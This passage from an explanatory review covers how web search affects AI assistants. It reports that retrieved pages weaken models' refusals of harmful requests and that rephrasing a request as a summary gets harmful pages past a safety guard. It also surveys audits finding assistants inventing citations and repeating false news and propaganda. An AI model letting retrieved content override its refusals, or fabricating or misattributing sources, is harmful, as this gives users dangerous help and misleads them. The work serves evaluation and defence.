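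The strongest evidence is that relevant pages make harmful replies more likely. The effect is large when the page contains the answer, and in some models a page on the same topic is enough. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in replies were often missing from the opposing pages, so the models must have supplied them from their training. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words but left the page's warnings in place, the models refused again. These findings make it more plausible that search helps explain why Sparrow did not improve on five of its rules.

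### Filters, reply checks and training

Filtering retrieved documents helps only if their content is making the replies unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act and 18.8% of those that opposed it, and it passed 75% of all the pages. In An and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect filter would have cut Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming that removing the unsafe documents lowered the risk for those questions to the level for safe documents. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, by contrast, removing the article with the answer returned most models to roughly their usual level of safety.

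Shortening the retrieved page does not reliably prevent the increase in harmfulness. When Nawal and colleagues replaced full pages with summaries, harmfulness was still 0.58 points above the level without a page. When they used only the passages that best matched the request, it was 0.88 points above that level, about the same as with the full page. This method keeps the most relevant text, which is also the text most likely to lead to harmful responses.

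Safety instructions recover part of the loss. Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to review the answer afterwards. The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 69–72% to 78–81%, still well below the 90% without search.

Filtering the finished reply had a larger effect. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the request and the reply, but not the retrieved page. Before filtering, 47.1% of replies from models that fetched a page scored 3 or more for harmfulness, compared with 28.7% without a page. After filtering, the figures were 5.1% and 3.6%. However, the guard wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of harmless outputs, far too many for most products.

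The results of She and colleagues favour leaving the sources out of such a check. When a guard's verdicts with and without documents differed, the one without documents was usually right. Running both checks and blocking a reply if either flags it would catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. Telling guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the changes on user messages were errors. Having gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts that changed by only 0.5 percentage points for user messages and 1.5 for replies.

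Checking the request and the page together before the model replies gave mixed results. In Nawal and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. It stopped only 35.0% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page. They think an attacker could exploit this gap. But summarising a page that warns about a danger is usually harmless, so Llama Guard 3 may have been right to let many of those pairs through.

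Safety training can include the search step. An and colleagues recommend training models to refuse harmful requests while they work with documents. *SafeSearch* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a search agent on ordinary questions and harmful requests. The agent receives rewards for safe, helpful final answers and a smaller reward for safe search queries.

In one example from *SafeSearch*, an agent trained without the query reward searches for dangerous information and gives a harmful answer. With the reward, it writes a safe query and gives a constructive answer. This single example doesn't show how often the method works. The paper also tests a simpler safeguard that skips the search when the system recognises a query as unsafe. If the system misses an unsafe query, the model still sees the retrieved documents.

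## Audits of assistants that search the web

Retrieved pages can weaken a model's refusals, but companies add search mainly to make answers more current and accurate. Outsiders can test whether search achieves this by questioning finished assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In some tests, journalists grade answers about the news. Other tests compare a reply with a document supplied in the prompt, or follow each citation to its source. These tests measure different things, so the same reply can get very different scores.

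### One reply, several scores

Suppose a user asks about the ferry between Varnes and Sandholm, two invented towns. The assistant's reply makes ten claims.

| Claim | Has a link | Linked page supports it | True | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: route, crossing time, capacity, owner, winter timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing went wrong |
| 6: a ticket costs €6 | Yes | Yes | No | Bad source: the page is out of date |
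| 7: the ferry carried 90,000 people last year | Yes | No | No | Misread source: the figure covers two ferries |
| 8: the ferry is named after a local poet | Yes | No | Yes | The link leads to the timetable |
| 9: the name of the company's director | No | – | No | No search: the model relied on old training data |
| 10: no strike is planned | No | – | No | Poor query: it left out the ferry's name |

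Citation coverage is the share of claims that carry a citation, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Citation support is the share of cited claims that the cited page supports, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all claims that are true, here 6 of 10 (claims 1 to 5 and claim 8), or 60%.

Six of the ten claims are true and six have a supporting link, but the six with support include the false ticket price and leave out the true claim about the poet. Deleting the links from claims 7 and 8 would raise citation support to 100% without making the reply more accurate.

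Tests that grade whole replies, as LaMDA's groundedness score did, give higher error rates than tests that grade each claim separately, because one bad claim is enough to fail a long reply.

### Journalists grade answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", which means adding opinions that the source didn't express.

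The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the replies, and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant issues most often involved sourcing (31% of replies), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). A reply could fail on sourcing because it had no sources, so the 45% isn't the share of replies with false statements. The 20% is closer to that share, though it also includes replies with altered quotations.

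Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its replies, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Excluding Gemini would lower the share of replies with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%. The subject also mattered. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 48% of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but only 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

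The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Few users do this, and it may have pushed the assistants towards unsuitable pages. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. The journalists' employers also have a stake in the results, since the report calls for publishers to have more control and for regulators to act. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes how a Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and found similar problems.

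The BBC had run an earlier round by itself. The share of replies in its sample with significant issues fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. The BBC's part of the second round had at most 120 replies to the shared questions, so the 37% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026. By then, those figures described free products from more than a year earlier, and the share of people in the Reuters Institute's survey who used chatbots for news had reached 10%.

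### Checking a reply against a supplied document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025) tests models without search. Each prompt contains a document and a request, and the model must write a long reply that fulfils the request and stays faithful to the document.

This design shows whether a model misreads or embellishes a text it was given. In the ferry example, it would catch the misread passenger figure but not the ticket price, which the reply repeats faithfully from the page. The design also can't reveal a poor query.

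Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also object, in *HalluHard*, that testing whether a model stays within a document partly measures how well it follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact from its training fails such a test, although it invented nothing. A lawyer who wants a summary of one contract needs that strictness, but someone asking a general question may not.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds three tests to the document test. They cover answers from the model's own memory, answers with a search tool, and questions about images. The document test now uses improved judges, so its new scores aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. The difference between a model's memory and search scores doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different tasks. Measuring that benefit requires asking the same questions with search on and off.

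### Following every citation, with search on and off

Fan and colleagues ran that comparison on deliberately difficult questions. Easier questions would have shown little, because GPT-5 with search answers 95.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The assistant answers one, and another language model then writes two follow-up questions as the user. Every message includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, the researchers sample up to five claims from each reply and check whether the cited source exists and whether it contains what the reply attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. A programming reply counts as a hallucination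 if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

The table shows hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Court cases | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
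| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. Most of the benefit was in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on court cases and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming, but differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

Search helped the models cite real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

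Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model may then find a paper through search and still make up its contents. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Part of Opus 4.5's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to open rather than from reading them more carefully.

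These rates don't measure how often the assistants are wrong, because a true claim with the wrong link, like the one about the poet, counts as a hallucination. The condition without search is also artificial, because the model has to cite works from memory for every claim. Some of the improvement with search reflects how much easier it is to cite a page in the model's input.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three replies except in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

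More reasoning didn't reliably help. On court cases, GPT-5.2's rate without search fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more wrote longer replies with more sources, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

### Declining less often

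An assistant can avoid false answers by declining to answer. Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some made up by the researchers. The models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains some trace of a real item, so a guess has some chance of being right.

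NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tracked both outcomes since 2024. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts for each: a neutral question, a prompt that treats the claim as true, and a prompt written as if by someone who wants to produce misinformation. They then record whether each chatbot debunks the claim, gives no real answer, or repeats it, with or without a caution.

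NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares chatbot replies from August 2024 and August 2025. The share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard describes this as a structural trade-off in which chatbots that gained web search stopped declining prompts and began to repeat what they found on unreliable sites.

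The remaining replies were debunks, which rose from 51% to 65%. For every 100 prompts, there were 31 fewer refusals, 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, we can score each year by subtracting the false answers from the correct ones, and the score falls slightly, from 33 to 30. If a false answer does twice as much harm, the score falls from 15 to −5.

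The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists refusing a legitimate news question as an error. NewsGuard (2025) reports that the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% to 35% on its broader measure, which also counts non-responses as failures, although the headline of the same press release says that the average fail rate doubled.

Three other audits make the rise in false answers look less certain. The table adds the first audit (NewsGuard, 2024), the June 2025 audit in *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025). All figures are percentages of replies.

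| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, published July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The chatbots clearly refused to answer less often in 2025. However, the share of false answers changed by 12 percentage points between the first two audits, when the share of refusals hardly changed, and by 15 points between July and August 2025. Comparing the first audit with July 2025 would show false answers falling by a third, but their average share rose from 24% in the two 2024 audits to 28% in the three 2025 audits. The average share of debunks rose from 46% to 67% over the same period. On these averages, most of the lost refusals became correct answers.

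The swings are unsurprising because each audit tests every chatbot on the same set of only ten claims, so one convincing falsehood can cause errors in many chatbots at once. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, the same as the 2025 average.

The series also can't prove that search caused any of the changes, because companies replaced their models and adjusted their safeguards during the same year, and NewsGuard didn't test the same chatbots with search turned off. Perplexity's results don't fit the explanation. It had searched the web all along, yet The Decoder notes that it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated false claims almost half the time a year later. The broadcasters' results don't fit the explanation either. Refusals fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the international one, but the BBC found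 fewer significant issues.

The two audits also rank the products differently. Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues in the broadcasters' study but the second-lowest rate of false answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit (16.7%, behind Claude's 10%). Perplexity did best in the broadcasters' study and badly in NewsGuard's. NewsGuard used 30 prompts per chatbot, so one reply changes a score by 3.3 percentage points, but the rankings also differ because the audits measure different things. A correct answer with a useless link fails on sourcing in the broadcasters' study but counts as a successful debunk in NewsGuard's.

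### Chatbots against ordinary search results

A more recent test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), compares chatbots with the search results a user could read instead. NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the questions to four search engines and six chatbots with internet access.

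The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. That figure isn't comparable with those in NewsGuard's own series, because NPR didn't use prompts from people trying to produce misinformation. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Both standards were lenient, since a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated it. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories and Bing's failed to debunk most of them, so adding a language model to a search engine doesn't by itself determine whether it debunks false stories.

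The AI answers and the search results linked to state-controlled media at largely similar rates. Better sources therefore don't seem to explain the chatbots' advantage, which may come from how they weigh what they find. For instance, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media. Claude, however, cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded.

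Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got worse results in August, when several models gave it misinformation about fake images and other false claims before and after it published articles about them. A correct page on the web helps only if the assistant finds it and gives it enough weight.

### Tracing an error to its stage

Outside auditors can read the reply and its links but seldom know what the assistant searched for, so they can identify some kinds of error much more easily than others.

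Errors caused by not searching are easiest to study when researchers can turn search off. In HalluHard, for example, most of the faulty references disappeared once the models could search.

A poor query is the hardest error to detect. According to NPR, Google says its AI Overviews can run several related searches in the background and combine the results. If one of those searches goes wrong, users may not be able to tell from the reply.

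Reputable news outlets can also be bad sources. In June 2025, posts online claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during its war with Israel. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au carried the story. Six days after the story first appeared, Talbot and Olson found that six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact, although the airline had denied it and flight records contradicted it. A rule to trust established newspapers would have made this error more likely. NewsGuard identified other causes of such errors, including subjects that only propagandists have written about and foreign-linked websites that pose as local news outlets (Euronews, 2025).

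An assistant can also misread a good source. In one HalluHard example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it requires the benchmark's questions to have answers that don't change over time, so checking only the link would miss the error.

Sometimes the linked source doesn't contain the claim. In its reply about Musk, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information. NPR also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated and the rest lacked citations, so in the terms of the ferry example, this is mostly a problem of coverage.

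### Graders and objections

HalluHard's automatic grader uses GPT-5-mini to plan searches, read web pages and PDFs, and judge each claim. To check it, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The grader agreed with their joint verdict on references 97.0% of the time and on content 87.9% of the time. SAFE, an older grader that reads only short search excerpts, agreed on content 81.8% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so the new grader comes fairly close to a human standard. But it matched their verdict on only about seven more claims than SAFE did, and the comparison did not cover court cases or medicine.

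Grading errors also make models look more alike. If a grader mislabels 12% of claims in each direction, a true failure rate of 20% appears as 27%, and a true rate of 60% appears as 58%. HalluHard's grader normally judges a claim from about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, so it may miss support elsewhere in a long document. It also couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned, so Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search.

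Human verdicts depend on the scoring rules. NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it opened with a correct answer, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI wrote that the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally. Le Point had not reported this, and the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. NPR didn't count the reply as a debunk, although Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

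Google objected that many of its "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The objection about context and links is weak where the warning comes late, because a user who stops after the opening paragraph is left with the falsehood. The rarity of the queries is a good reason not to treat NPR's failure rate as the rate for news questions in general, but it matters less for the comparison between chatbots and search results, which used the same queries.

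NewsGuard has been criticized for using leading and malicious prompts that provoke false answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says this is deliberate, because some real users start from false assumptions and others want propaganda. Such users exist, but a rate that weights each kind of prompt equally doesn't tell an ordinary user what to expect. NewsGuard also benefits commercially from a high failure rate, because it sells AI companies data for reducing false claims and uses the 35% figure to promote its own AI product.

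Microsoft told NPR that its answers are grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, and Google has updated some of its responses. Repeating the same questions would now show an improvement even if the systems handled new falsehoods no better. Auditors therefore need new claims for every round, which makes results harder to compare over time.
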